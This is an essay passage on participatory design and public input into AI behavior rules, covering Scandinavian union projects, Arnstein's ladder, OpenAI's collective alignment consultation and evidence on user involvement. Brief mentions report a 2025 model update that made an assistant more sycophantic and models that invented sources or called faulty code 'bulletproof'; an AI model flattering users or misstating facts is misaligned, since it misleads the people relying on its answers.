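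*Participatory Design that Matters* (Bødker and Kyng, 2018) gives examples of what the project found in one factory. The design of a new production planning system made more overtime inevitable. Its shop-floor terminals accepted data but displayed none, so workers could report on their jobs but not see how production was going. Workers also could not program the factory's new computer-controlled machines on the shop floor, which left them with less flexibility and control.

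A worker who tried the terminal for an hour might have asked for larger keys, but discovering the overtime required studying how the whole system planned production. Management's consultants had little reason to do that for the workers. A teenager shown sample replies from an AI assistant can likewise object to their wording, but she can't tell from them whether the developer plans to sell monitoring features to parents.

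Researchers on the Swedish DEMOS project (1975–1979) started from the view that employers used computers to rationalize work and reduce the skill it required, and that workers and employers had a basic conflict that no discussion could remove. They therefore proposed a negotiation model in which the two sides would bargain over computers as opponents. The Danish DUE project (1977–1980) similarly tried to build up the unions' own knowledge of computer systems.

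### Study groups, agreements and laws

Researchers later named this strategy the collective resource approach. Its premise was that workers could not gain real control merely by joining management's design projects. Kraft and Bansler explain that management often appointed people who did not represent the union, and that union representatives who did take part were likely to become "hostages" with no real influence.

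Under this approach, a union was to join management's project only if it also set up its own study group. The group, made up of union members and often outside consultants, would do its own research on the technology and the organization of work, and develop demands that the members supported. The union would then negotiate with management on that basis. National unions were supposed to help by training shop stewards, sponsoring research and negotiating framework agreements for local unions to use.

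For the family rule, the equivalent would be a teenagers' group that met without the developer, hired its own engineer and ran its own tests on the model. The group could then bring the developer a dozen conversations in which the assistant missed a threat of violence. Without such a group, the teenagers could react only to replies the developer chose to show them.

The metalworkers' project led to textbooks, vocational training and technology agreements, which are contracts between an employer and a union about the introduction and use of new technology. The first agreement was signed at A/S Viking Askim in 1973. Unlike a design workshop, such a contract lets the union hold the employer to its commitments after the researchers leave.

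Legislation followed in Norway and Sweden. Section 12 of Norway's 1977 work environment act required employers to keep workers and their representatives informed about systems for planning and performing work, and about planned changes to them. It also called for adequate training and for workers to take part in designing the systems. Sweden's Co-Determination Act, which took effect the same year, required employers to negotiate with the union before making major changes, but employers could still decide most matters if the talks failed.

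Such rights guaranteed employees a hearing more than a particular outcome. According to Kraft and Bansler, the Danish Agreement of Collaboration required employers to notify employees of planned changes and listen to their responses. Employers could then introduce any technology that the law and the collective agreement allowed. Employees could ask for outside mediation but could not strike while the agreement was in force.

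### The dispute over the projects' effect

Kraft and Bansler concluded in 1992 that the collective resource approach had not greatly affected daily practice in Scandinavian workplaces, and that neither employers nor national unions had widely accepted it. They relied mainly on Danish research and the failed UTOPIA pilot at *Aftonbladet*. One Danish study found that local unions seldom had the time or knowledge to carry out the strategy. Union officials gave it low priority, and it often depended on one or two enthusiasts. Employees usually became involved after management had made the important decisions, and in many companies it was hard to identify a specific decision that a union could contest. Another study, of four Danish cases, found that the unions mostly tried to stop or delay new technology and felt powerless to influence it.

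Kraft and Bansler gave two deeper reasons. First, most union officials and members believed in cooperating with employers, and many shop stewards were reluctant to take part in a strategy that assumed conflict. Second, the national unions had influence through central agreements and joint committees with the employers' associations, and local groups that made independent demands threatened that arrangement. The strong institutions that made the projects possible also limited their spread.

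Morten Kyng, a Danish computer scientist who had worked on several of the projects, replied in *Collective Resources Meets Puritanism* (1994). According to his opponents, he argued that they had misrepresented the research and presented their own opinions as findings. He said that the approach had continued to develop and its researchers had always understood its limits. As evidence, he quoted a text he and Pelle Ehn published in 1987, which admitted that a local union could not really compete with management's resources.

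Bansler and Kraft (1994), in *Privilege and Invisibility in the New Work Order*, answered that the same text had just called the strategy "workable and most useful" in practice, and that their verdict came from other Scandinavian researchers and their own long-term study of Denmark. They conceded that they had been mistaken about who paid for the early projects, which was governments and not the unions. But they quoted Kyng's own account of how a Danish government council approved one of the grants. The council had been unwilling to fund a project with labor until the union federation let it know, unofficially, that refusing would lead to a change in the council's membership. The project's researchers got their money through political pressure that a local study group could not exert on an employer.

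Bansler and Kraft's main complaint in the rejoinder was that each generation of projects had paid less attention to workers' interests and more to cooperation between designers and users, while continuing to speak of democracy. They thought it worthwhile to give some workers better tools, but such tools did not determine how fast people had to work or whether they would keep their jobs. They expected American employers, who rarely had to deal with a union, to adopt whichever methods suited them and to decide for themselves what "participation" meant.

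Bjerknes and Bratteteig asked instead how participation in design could contribute to democracy at all. They thought the metalworkers' project succeeded because it combined local action with a central strategy. What workers learned in one factory went into textbooks and agreements that helped workers elsewhere, and central agreements gave local unions a framework for their own demands. Later projects improved the design process but depended on an employer's willingness to use the outcome. Without that willingness, they warn, participation becomes "a pleasant experiment" for those involved.

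Bjerknes and Bratteteig describe this as a move from politics to ethics. In the 1970s, researchers tried to change the laws and institutions within which people designed systems. From the mid-1980s, they increasingly relied on individual designers to behave well. Unlike a doctor or nurse, a designer in conflict with an employer had no professional organization to turn to. A public-input team inside an AI company is in a similar position. Its members may want to honor what participants said, but their employer can overrule them.

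The two assessments are easier to reconcile than the tone of the dispute suggests, because a law can give every worker a right that few local unions have time to use. Kraft and Bansler asked whether ordinary workplaces had changed, and their best evidence came from Denmark, while Bjerknes and Bratteteig gave credit for agreements and laws, with their best example from Norway. Bjerknes and Bratteteig had themselves written in 1994 that user participation had only a limited effect on democracy in working life, though it may have strengthened workers' control in their own workplaces. The Norwegian law is also imperfect evidence for a strategy based on conflict, because it grew out of a program that the union federation ran jointly with the employers.

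Kyng later came closer to his critics. In their 2018 paper, Bødker and Kyng write that the design techniques survived, while the idea of promoting democracy together with strong partners was largely forgotten. They connect this loss to the weakening of the unions. They want researchers to form such partnerships again, and they do not conclude that the original strategy was a mistake.

Anyone who wants to influence an AI developer will find it even harder than in the Danish case to work out where the decision is made. For example, the participants in Anthropic's public-input experiment could not have negotiated over how heavily to weight the harmlessness data, because they did not know the setting existed.

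### TCO labels

One union initiative did reach offices around the world. TCO, a Swedish confederation of unions for professional and white-collar employees, created a label for computer displays. From 1992, a manufacturer could use the label if its display stayed within limits on electric and magnetic fields and saved power when idle. Later versions added ergonomic and environmental requirements. Bødker and Kyng call the label an important exception to the unions' failure to offer technological alternatives. They write that it became so common that people often forgot it was connected to a union.

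The label probably spread because it required little work from each workplace. Study groups took up members' time at every company, and members had to learn about the technology before they could negotiate. For the label, specialists tested each display model once, and any buyer could then put "TCO-certified" in a purchase order. Manufacturers sold the same displays in many countries, so it could be cheaper to meet the Swedish requirements everywhere than to build a separate version for Sweden. Employers had little reason to object, because using screens with weaker magnetic fields did not reduce their authority.

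That last advantage also limits the method. A label for the Norwegian factory's terminals could have required them to display information as well as collect it, but it could not have made management give workers the time or authority to act on that information.

Schools could use their purchasing power in a similar way for the family rule. Teachers' unions, youth organizations and school authorities might agree on a privacy standard and pay a laboratory to test assistants against it. Schools would buy only those that passed. A developer that wanted the contracts would have to meet the standard, even if it had ignored the same requests in a workshop.

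The comparison with displays is imperfect because software is much easier to vary. The developer could give schools a version with stricter instructions and leave its public assistant unchanged. The parent who asks for help at home would be using the public one, so the standard would need to cover the developer's consumer product. The developer can also change a model after the laboratory has certified it, whereas a monitor stays the same, so the laboratory would need to repeat its tests.

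### Arnstein's ladder and token participation

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on federal programs for poor neighborhoods in American cities, published the essay *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*. Officials in these programs often invited residents to take part without letting them change anything. Arnstein ranked eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens had over the outcome. The last column of the table applies each kind to the family rule.

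| Rung | What happens | Example for the family rule |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizens run the program | A families' organization runs its own assistant |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizens have the main say over part of the program | The group writes the rule, and the developer must adopt it |
| 6. Partnership | Citizens and officials share decisions through negotiation | Neither the group nor the developer can change the rule alone |
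| 5. Placation | A few citizens get seats but others can overrule them | Two teenagers join an advisory board |
| 4. Consultation | Officials ask for opinions without promising to act on them | The developer surveys families |
| 3. Informing | Officials tell citizens what will happen | The developer publishes the rule |
| 2. Therapy | Officials try to correct the citizens' attitudes | A workshop teaches teenagers to accept monitoring |
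| 1. Manipulation | Officials use citizens to make a plan look popular | The developer cites teenagers' attendance at a launch as approval |

Arnstein classed the bottom two rungs as nonparticipation, the next three as degrees of tokenism, and the top three as degrees of citizen power. By this standard, even a sincere and careful consultation is tokenism, because the people who ask for advice remain free to ignore it. Good advice sometimes persuades them, but the participants can't tell in advance whether it will, and they have no remedy if it doesn't.

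Arnstein thought partnerships worked best where residents had an organization that their leaders answered to and money to hire their own experts. The Scandinavian approach tried to give workers both. That aim helps explain why researchers put so much effort into union study groups, which management did not control, rather than asking for more seats in management's own groups.

Arnstein's ladder treats citizens and officials as two uniform blocks, a weakness she recognized. If a parents' association took full control of the family rule, the process would reach the top rung, yet the teenagers might be worse off than under a developer that only consulted everyone. The ladder measures how much power the participants have, but not whether the right people are among them. A developer could also have good reasons to keep some decisions for itself, such as whether its assistant may ever encourage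 suicide.

Mona Sloane and colleagues raised a similar concern in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). They warned of "participation-washing", in which an organization involves people to make a system look more legitimate than it is. They also pointed out that many people already contribute to machine learning, for example by labeling data, without recognition or a say in the product. These people need acknowledgment and fair pay more than another invitation to contribute.

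Abeba Birhane and colleagues made a related argument in *Power to the People?* (2022), which reviews the promise of participatory AI and the ways companies can co-opt it. In one of their cases, the New Zealand broadcaster Te Hiku Media collected recordings of Māori speech from its community, used them to develop speech technology, and kept control of the data. A company that wanted the recordings would have had to accept the community's terms. The parents and teenagers who advise an assistant's developer usually lack that leverage because they own nothing the developer needs as much.

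### OpenAI's public consultations

In May 2023 OpenAI launched Democratic Inputs to AI, a grant program that paid outside teams to experiment with ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. OODAloop, a technology news site, reported that the program led to a Collective Alignment team inside OpenAI, which was to collect public input on how the models behaved and build it into the company's products. The grant teams could design methods of participation but could not make OpenAI use them.

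*Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions that the company also ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people. *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a fuller consultation with about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their answers in their own languages.

Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, without reading the Model Spec. OpenAI had chosen the prompts because people might reasonably disagree about the best reply. For each prompt, participants ranked four replies and explained their ranking. They also scored criteria that OpenAI had written for judging the replies, and wrote some of their own.

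OpenAI then had a reasoning model, the Model Spec Ranker, rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the ranker about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lowest on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The figure of 80 percent is less impressive than it looks. If OpenAI counted agreement on each pair of replies, random rankings would match people's half the time, and 80 percent would be three-fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. OpenAI also notes that the ranker had already been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Its rankings might have matched those of many participants even without the document. Running the ranker with and without the Spec would have helped to separate the Spec's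 effect from that of the earlier training.

The researchers tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted amendments, and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the feedback, drafted amendments, and used a model to check whether the participants' written reasons supported each one. The human-led method found a concern about indirect signs of suicidal intent that the automated one missed, but it would be slow with a much larger group.

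The proposals then went through OpenAI's internal review. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a summary by a software vendor, lists the main results:

| Subject | Decision | Reason or detail |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad or unspecified audience | Adopted | Clarifies that the model may write it, whatever the topic |
| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | Rejected, despite substantial support | Could enable individualized political targeting on a large scale |
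| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred, although participants supported it | Needs more research and product development |

OpenAI had a good argument for rejecting tailored political content. The danger comes from sending a million different messages, each designed for its reader, but a participant who judges one persuasive message to one voter sees little harm in it. The exercise didn't ask participants to consider the larger scale, and OpenAI acknowledges that they judged replies without weighing such tradeoffs. It would be irresponsible for a company to copy every majority preference into its rules.

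But the participants never had a chance to hear and answer this argument. OpenAI chose the prompts, interpreted the answers, drafted the proposals, and decided which to accept. It reports that it did not check the final proposals with them. In that respect they had a weaker position than Danish employees under the Agreement of Collaboration, who learned what management planned and could respond beforehand. OpenAI could have shown the panel its draft decisions and reasons, asked for a second round of views, and published what changed. This would have taken little more work than the first round, and some supporters of tailored content might have changed their minds.

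The consultation also had the least influence over the rules on which people most need a say. OpenAI said it would be less likely to adopt a change the higher the rule stood in its hierarchy of instructions. Users can often override a low-level default, such as the model's tone, by asking for something else, so they can get what they want even if the consultation leaves the default unchanged. Nobody can override the top-level rules in a conversation. Many of these rules guard against catastrophic harm, which is a good reason to be cautious about changing them, but the public should still be able to discuss them because people who disagree with such a rule remain subject to it whenever they use the model.

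The 2025 exercise belongs on the fourth rung of Arnstein's ladder. Anthropic's experiment gave participants more influence over the text, because Huang and colleagues trained a model on principles the public had endorsed, but the company still decided which model to release. OpenAI's staff likewise have the final say over the Model Spec, although OpenAI says that public feedback has led to many changes since the first version.

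### Binding an AI developer

A company has little reason to give up the final say unless the other side has something the company wants or can cause it trouble. The Scandinavian unions had unusual leverage of this kind. Kraft and Bansler put private-sector union membership in the Scandinavian countries at about 90 percent in 1992, compared with about 15 percent of workers in the United States. Even so, Danish workers had no veto over technology. An assistant's users are far more numerous, but they are not organized. One parent who cancels a subscription costs the developer almost nothing, and the teenager may not have a subscription to cancel.

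Workers can still bargain with the employers who use AI. In July 2025, after a strike of almost a year, members of the American performers' union SAG-AFTRA approved an agreement with video game companies. The companies must get a performer's consent before using AI to make a digital replica of them, and performers can suspend that consent for new material during a strike. The agreement limits what employers may do with the technology, but it doesn't give performers a say in how an AI company trains a general-purpose model.

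Such agreements suit the layered proposal of Suresh and colleagues, in which people participate mainly in decisions about particular uses. Nurses could negotiate with their hospital over software that summarizes consultations, and the contract could require a nurse to check every summary. The nurses would not have to persuade the company that built the underlying model. Bødker's *Creating conditions for participation* argued in the 1990s that designers could still learn from the union projects how to create such conditions, although corporations had changed a great deal since those projects.

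The family group has no employer to bargain with, so it would need an agreement with the developer. A developer might sign one to win school contracts, or because a law required it to negotiate with the people its rules affect. A law that only required it to notify and listen to them would be easier to pass, but the Danish experience suggests that the developer would still make most decisions. The group would also need its own money, since teenagers with homework and parents with jobs cannot test a model every month without paid help. If the developer provides the money, it should use a fund that it cannot cut off when it dislikes the results.

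The agreement could require the developer to give notice before changing the family rule, let the group's engineer test each new model, and send disputes to an outside arbitrator. Because no developer can guarantee that a trained model will never break the rule, the agreement could set a maximum failure rate instead, measured separately for conversations with and without signs of danger. If a new model exceeded the limit, the developer would have to keep the old one for these requests, or stop the assistant from giving any help with locked phones, until the group's tests showed that the problem was fixed.

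## Revising the specification once the system is in use

An agreement could stop the developer from dropping the family rule, but the group may later want to change the rule. Suppose the group wrote it for parents who paste in a few screenshots, and a year later the assistant can read a phone's notifications all day and send the parent a summary. Nobody discussed constant monitoring, and the agreed danger signs were meant for single conversations. Designers in the older traditions ran into such surprises so often that many stopped treating a design as finished at release.

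### Values that appear late

People often discover what they value only when they encounter a technology. In *The value of values*, Halloran, Hornecker and colleagues (2009) reviewed three projects in which they designed uses for sensors and portable devices with potential users. They found that participants expressed values whether or not anyone tried to elicit them. When the researchers toured ten homes to ask about household technology, the owners preferred to talk about how their possessions reflected on them. One family, who displayed a printout of the tides to suggest that they went sailing, admitted that they didn't.

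In another project, children and teenagers invented uses for sensors. Designers of such systems had mostly understood privacy as keeping outsiders from knowing what happens in a house. The participants also wanted privacy from the people they lived with. One of their ideas was a sensor to warn whoever was in the bathroom that somebody was coming.

Values also changed during the work. At Chawton House, an English country estate, the researchers spent six months with three curators designing a portable guide for visitors. All three curators gave tours along the same route and worried that visitors left to themselves would miss something. The researchers cut recordings of these tours into short clips, then wandered the estate with the curators and played each clip from a laptop at the right spot. One curator said, "Part of it is giving the visitor control, isn't it?" The curators eventually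 accepted tours with no human guide and no fixed order.

The researchers already wanted visitors to roam, so they may have persuaded the curators to agree. Halloran and colleagues reply that the curators rediscovered a value they already held. In the first workshop, one curator had explained that the garden's designers meant to tempt people to wander off and investigate. That reply is plausible, but it is the researchers' own account of projects they ran, and it cannot show how often people's values change once a product is in ordinary use. *Values in repair* extends the idea beyond design, arguing that people also sustain and change values when they repair and maintain technology.

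### Design in use

Participatory designers had usually organized participation around a development project, which ends when the software is delivered. Dittrich, Eriksen and Hansson (2002), in *PD in the Wild*, argue that much of the design happens afterwards. In two Swedish municipalities, they studied what they call "design in use", the ways people interpret, combine, adapt and further develop software while doing their jobs.

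In Ronneby, the head of information was adapting a system for publishing documents. She worked mostly by phone with its developer, who lived about 350 miles away. She wanted to give people in several roles the same access rights, which the software did not allow, so he made a note to add this to the next version. Three personnel secretaries also met to plan how they would use the system for job advertisements. Their offices were next door to each other, but they had never compared how they worked and were surprised by how much their methods differed.

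In Sölvesborg, the researchers told the head of a public service office they wanted to meet the system's designers. "The designers? That's us!" she answered. Her team used more than 20 applications from 17 suppliers and chose new ones itself. Its favorite was a program for booking tennis courts and meeting rooms, made by a small firm with about 250 customers. The firm held eight to ten customer meetings a year and released 15 to 20 new versions. It described each version's changes, and customers decided whether to download it.

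These arrangements depended on software that staff could adapt without reprogramming, which researchers call tailorable. They also needed someone on site with the skill and time to adapt it, and a lasting way for that person to reach the supplier. Dittrich and colleagues found that the municipalities gave this local work little official recognition or money. Municipalities that worked less closely with Ronneby's developer struggled with his constant changes and delays.

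Some software engineers had come to similar conclusions. Dittrich and colleagues point to Extreme Programming, a method in which a team releases small working versions and can adjust the requirements after each one.

### The Danish labor inspection service

Local changes still have to fit with decisions made elsewhere in an organization. In 1990, researchers from Aarhus University began working with the local branch of the Danish labor inspection service, which checks health and safety in companies. They wanted to design software with the staff and help the branch keep developing it after the researchers left.

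The researchers built a prototype on a Macintosh to show how the branch's separate computer systems could work together. Headquarters in Copenhagen then decided to buy PCs. As Bødker recounts, the researchers considered abandoning the project but stayed on as consultants and began moving their prototypes to the PCs. The branch could expect little help from the computing department at headquarters.

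The inspectors began writing their own letters in the word processor WordPerfect and adapted it with buttons, standard forms and collections of legally valid phrases. At first they copied useful changes from one another. Later, two inspectors became the branch's official tailors alongside their normal work, and a programmer ran the network. According to Bødker's *Mediating technical platforms to support the development of shared work practices*, colleagues passed ideas to the tailors, who turned them into standards for the whole branch, and each PC downloaded the latest standards at startup each morning. The tailors told everyone about changes that might disrupt their work and explained the purpose. Staff could ignore any changes they did not want, except for some to things like the network.

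Trigg and Bødker (1994), in *From Implementation to Design*, attribute this growing order partly to the need to share results across user groups. This order gave everyone access to the same improvements, but staff then rarely made their own standards outside the official process. The tailors understood inspection work well, but they struggled to do two jobs at once and lacked the training to rethink the software more radically.

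Their influence also had limits. They could improve the letters an inspector sent, but meanwhile control over the work became more centralized and managers increasingly measured it in numbers. Most inspectors cared about the quality of inspections, while management was more concerned with efficiency. The researchers suffered a setback when a new manager arrived from outside at the end of 1991, because they had relied on informal trust that the new manager did not share. Bødker writes that more clearly defined roles would have been better.

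The changes did not suit everyone in the office. Secretaries had typed the letters and kept the files, and most of them feared for their jobs once the inspectors did both. They also thought the inspectors filed less carefully, which could make documents hard to find years later.

### Users, operators and developers

People can revise an AI assistant's behavior at three levels. In the table below, an operator is a company or institution that builds its own product on a developer's model.

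| Revision | Who makes it | Whose replies change | Example for the family rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal setting | The user | That user's | A parent asks the assistant to suggest a conversation before anything else |
| Instruction to the model | The operator | Those of everyone using the operator's product | A parenting app tells the model never to identify a child's friends |
| Change to the model | The developer | Those of all users, including users of operators' products | The developer retrains the model to recognize a new danger sign |

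A personal setting suits choices that mainly affect the user, such as whether the assistant should question an impulsive dessert order, but not rules that protect someone else, such as the teenager.

Operators most resemble the tailors in Aarhus. A school or a company that runs a parenting app can learn what goes wrong in its own setting and rewrite its instructions in an afternoon, without retraining the model. But the tailors used the standards they wrote and met the colleagues who had to work with them. A company that sells an app to parents may never meet the teenagers it affects, and it has a commercial reason to side with the parents.

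Only the developer can change the model for everyone, so the developer is the natural one to correct a rule that fails everywhere, such as a list of danger signs that omits bullying. But the developer can also disrupt local arrangements unintentionally. An app's instructions may work because its staff spent months adjusting them to one model, and the next model may respond differently to the same words.

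### The misalignment diaries

In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) asked what users themselves would like to do when a language model's behavior does not fit their values. They recruited 12 researchers from engineering, the social sciences and the humanities who used such models as research assistants. Two weeks before a workshop, they gave each participant a diary for recording replies that seemed wrong for the situation. Participants noted what they had asked for, what was wrong with the reply, how they had responded and whether that had helped.

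The participants then met in small groups for about three hours, in four workshops. They discussed why the replies had bothered them and which values were at stake, without being given a list of values. Each group chose one problem and described how it would like to work with the model instead. Participants picked images to represent this relationship, and one compared using a model to herding goats, which are less obedient than sheep. Finally, they sketched controls.

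Most of the complaints were about ordinary work. Models invented sources, described faulty code as "bulletproof" and answered a broad question about movements against slavery mostly with American material. One participant spent longer correcting a model's drawing than it would have taken to draw it by hand. A few participants had little to complain about.

Many of the sketches would let users see a model's assumptions before changing them. One participant designed a world map showing where the material in an answer came from, with a compass for shifting the focus to another region. Others wanted sliders for trading one value against another, a way to rewind a conversation that had gone wrong, or a marker for replies based on a misunderstanding of the question. One group proposed a shared library of good prompts. Arzberger and colleagues think developers could build many such controls without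 retraining a model, for example by adding a user's choices to its instructions or by filtering several possible replies.

But participants did not want to supervise the model all the time. One knew no techniques for writing better prompts and "wasn't really interested to learn". Another suggested daily limits on use. Some preferred to stop using the model for certain tasks, which Arzberger and colleagues treat as a legitimate response to misalignment. They conclude that taking part should be optional, that systems should ask for it only when it is likely to matter, and that developers remain responsible for the harm their systems cause.

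The study is useful for finding possible controls, but it did not test any. The participants came from the researchers' own academic networks, and several of the sketches did not explain how a control would work. Participants often found it hard to identify the value at stake in a bad reply and then turn that value into a design, and a parent who has just read a frightening message would have even less patience for adjusting sliders.

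One diary entry also shows how user control can leave other people at risk. A participant had asked for advice on research with vulnerable people, and the model objected to a design that excluded anyone in the middle of a mental health crisis. The participant recognized that this objection was ethically problematic. But the people in crisis were not using the model, so their protection depended on the participant noticing the problem.

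### Community-defined value profiles

If users wrote such rules together, each would not have to start from scratch. Mayer (2025) proposes in *Infrastructuring Contestability* that communities write value profiles, which describe their preferences, rights and duties in a form software can read. A profile on fair commerce might require that canceling a subscription take no more steps than signing up. Users could belong to several communities and choose which profiles to activate in each situation. The AI application would follow those profiles and use published procedures to settle conflicts between them.

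Communities would revise their profiles continually, and members who lost an argument could "fork" a profile by copying it and changing the disputed part. Every profile would be subject to a set of rules that no community could override, based on human rights, law and widely accepted norms such as the protection of minors. Mayer says these rules need a broad democratic process behind them.

Profiles could make revision much easier than it is with a single behavior document. If youth workers discovered a new form of online grooming, they could add it to their profile within days, and every parent who used the profile would benefit. Mayer also warns that communities could harden into separate camps, large ones could overwhelm small ones, manipulators could infiltrate them, and users could struggle to manage so many profiles. The paper reports no trial and leaves empirical studies to future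 work.

It also gives most control to whoever activates the profile. A parent could choose a profile from a community that believes children have no claim to privacy, and the teenager's preferred profile would not affect the parent's conversation. Mayer provides for conflicts between users who share a space, but the teenager is not using the assistant here. Only the common rules could protect the teenager, so the family group would still have to argue about the content of those rules.

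One of Mayer's examples has the same problem. A police department using software to predict crime would have to publish its priorities as a profile, perhaps giving violent crime a weight of 10 and minor offenses a weight of 1. Outsiders could then test the software against those priorities before the department bought it. This would increase openness, but the department, rather than the residents it polices, would write the profile.

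### Unannounced changes and absent people

The booking firm's customers could read about a new version and decline it. Most people who use an AI assistant use a model that runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can replace it overnight without telling them. Users did not have to install the 2025 update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic. A parent might notice that the assistant had become more agreeable, but could hardly tell from one conversation whether it had also become more willing to help with spying.

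A notice of each change would help, but it would be harder to write than the booking firm's, because a developer has to test a retrained model to find out what changed, while a programmer who adds a button already knows. The notice should therefore include the old and new models' results on the family group's test conversations.

Those tests would have to be fairly large. Suppose the old model follows the rule in 95 percent of conversations and the new one in 90 percent, which doubles the failures. With 100 independent conversations per model, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 percentage points, so the group could not be confident that the new model was worse. With 1,000 per model, the margin falls to about 2 points, and the decline would be clear.

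The group would also need a way to act on what it learned. Staff in Aarhus could ignore most new standards, but letting each parent keep the old model would not help a teenager whose parent preferred the worse one. If a rule protects someone outside the conversation, the developer should correct it for everyone, after giving the group time to object. The group could meet at fixed intervals, and sooner if a new feature, such as the ability to read notifications, changed what the assistant could do.

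User complaints would not be enough to guide these meetings, because parents who got the help they wanted have no reason to report that the assistant gave it too readily. The developer could accept complaints from people without an account and treat an unusual one as possible evidence that the rule is wrong, in line with the argument for dissent as feedback. But a friend whose secret appeared in a parent's screenshot will usually not know that an assistant explained it, so the group would also need to interview teenagers again.

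## Evidence on whether these methods work

The family group could learn from interviews how teenagers were getting on under its rule, but not whether a rule the developer had written alone would have served them just as well. Whether participation works also depends on what counts as success. People who say it works may mean that users are satisfied, that the system does its job well, that it respects the values in its specification, or that the people it affects keep a say in decisions about it. An assistant that instantly explained every message could satisfy parents and do its job well while their children lost all privacy.

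### User satisfaction and system quality

Most of the statistical evidence concerns business software. In *A systematic review on the relationship between user involvement and system success* (2015), Bano and Zowghi gathered 87 empirical studies published between 1980 and 2012. User involvement contributed to success in 52 of them and did harm in 12, and the result was unclear in the other 23. This count gives a small survey the same weight as a large one, and it doesn't show how big the benefit was.

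*The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development* (He and King, 2008) combined the results of 82 studies and found that participation had a small to moderate benefit, stronger for users' attitudes, such as satisfaction, than for productivity. By a common convention, a correlation of 0.1 is small and one of 0.3 is moderate. Even at 0.3, differences in participation would account for only 9 percent of the variation in outcomes (0.3² = 0.09).

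Many studies of this kind rely on questionnaires in which the same people report how much they participated and how good the system is. People who spent months on a project have a reason to think it turned out well, and cheerful people may rate everything highly. Either tendency would produce a correlation between reported participation and reported quality even if participation made no difference to the software. Error counts and task times depend less on mood, but they are of little use for measuring whether people like working with the system.

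The cause may also run backwards. Users tend to keep coming to the meetings of a project that is going well, so success may produce participation. Managers may also call users in to rescue a failing project, which would make participation look harmful. Or some other factor, such as money, may affect both. Suppose well-funded projects are more likely to involve users and more likely to succeed, but participation itself has no effect:

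| Projects | Successes where users took part | Successes where they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Well funded | 32 of 40 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Poorly funded | 4 of 10 (40%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| All | 36 of 50 (72%) | 24 of 50 (48%) |

A researcher who ignored funding would conclude that participation raised the success rate by 24 percentage points.

Participatory designers have mostly described single projects. In *Participatory Design Projects*, Clement, Griffiths and van den Besselaar (1992) tried to find out what had become of a group of them. They wrote to one author from each of 25 papers, drawn from a decade of conferences held by an international working group on computers and work. Fifteen replied, and the researchers examined the ten most substantive replies, which covered projects in seven countries, including UTOPIA and the Florence project with nurses. Clement and van den Besselaar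 published a better-known version of the study in 1993. All the information came from researchers describing their own projects, and those whose projects had failed may have been less likely to reply.

When a project set out to build software, people usually kept using it afterwards. Continued use is better evidence of quality than a questionnaire, but it also depends on how much power the users have. The Florence nurses used their pilot system until the computer crashed the following year. They wanted it back, but the supplier never got the computer working again, although its contract required this. Clement and colleagues attribute the supplier's refusal partly to the nurses' weak position in the hospital.

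Low satisfaction can also mislead, because participation can make users more critical. Peter Mambrey, who worked on the German projects in the sample, found that participation did not by itself make people more willing to accept a system, because it made them more aware of the gap between what they had wanted and what the specialists designed. A teenager who learned in the family group how easily an assistant misreads a joke might give it a lower but better-informed rating than a classmate who had never thought about it.

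### Respect for the stated values

Value-sensitive design is meant to produce systems that support particular values, so the obvious test is whether finished systems do. Reviewers have mostly checked whether design teams carried out the method, which is easier.

Winkler and Spiekermann (2018), in *Twenty years of value sensitive design*, found 229 contributions published between 1996 and 2016 and could read 219 of them. Of these, 106 came from related fields and used none of the approach's three kinds of investigation. Another 63 only analyzed values conceptually, 22 dealt with particular techniques, and 11 proposed extensions to the approach. The remaining 17 developed a technology using conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. They include the phone-monitoring and bus studies. The review also recorded which steps these 17 projects reported:

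| Step | Projects, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Proposed technical measures to support the values | 17 |
| Described their empirical methods well enough for others to repeat | 11 |
| Explicitly identified possible harms and benefits | 9 |
| Recognized that values might conflict | 7 |
| Went back and forth between the investigations | 4 |
| Gave a specific or repeatable method for identifying stakeholders | 3 |
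| Used a structured, repeatable method for handling conflicts | 1 |

The only structured method for handling conflicts was value dams and flows. Winkler and Spiekermann find it alarming that so few projects moved back and forth between investigations, since the approach depends on each investigation correcting the others. Some teams may have done so without reporting it, because conference papers are short and usually make a project look tidier than it was. Companies may also use the approach without publishing anything. But someone trying to learn the method from these papers often could not find out how a team chose its stakeholders or settled a conflict.

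All 17 projects proposed technical measures, such as encryption for security, but a measure can fail to protect its intended value. To find out whether a phone-monitoring app with an emergency exception respected privacy, someone would have to check how often parents declared false emergencies. Winkler and Spiekermann call for examples of good practice evaluated for long-term effects. Concern about the technical side continued in Gerdes and Frandsen's 2023 review of almost three decades of value-sensitive design, subtitled "what happened to the technical investigations?"

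De Masi and colleagues cite a figure of nine articles out of 819 for healthcare AI, which comes from *Searching for Value Sensitive Design in Applied Health AI* (Long, Novak and Walsh, 2025). Long and colleagues searched PubMed, a medical research database, for work on AI, design and values published from 2022 to January 2024. They screened the 819 results, considered 70 in full and kept nine. The 819 were everything the search terms returned, including papers unrelated to healthcare, so the ratio does not mean that about 1 percent of healthcare AI projects used value-sensitive design.

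The nine studies are also weaker evidence of adoption than they seem, because Long and colleagues counted a study if it used elements of the approach, even if it never named it. Six of the nine addressed value identification, the main element, and only two reached the prototype stage. Most focused on values that matter to an individual or a profession, such as trust and autonomy, and few dealt with equity or justice.

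In one of these studies, 17 patients, clinicians and designers discussed software that predicts a patient's risk of death, so that doctors know when to talk with the patient about future care. They disagreed on questions such as who should see the prediction. The design team then decided to explore other ways to fit the software into clinical work, and to make clear that the prediction was only for starting such conversations. Participation evidently changed the team's plans, but the study didn't measure whether patients were better off.

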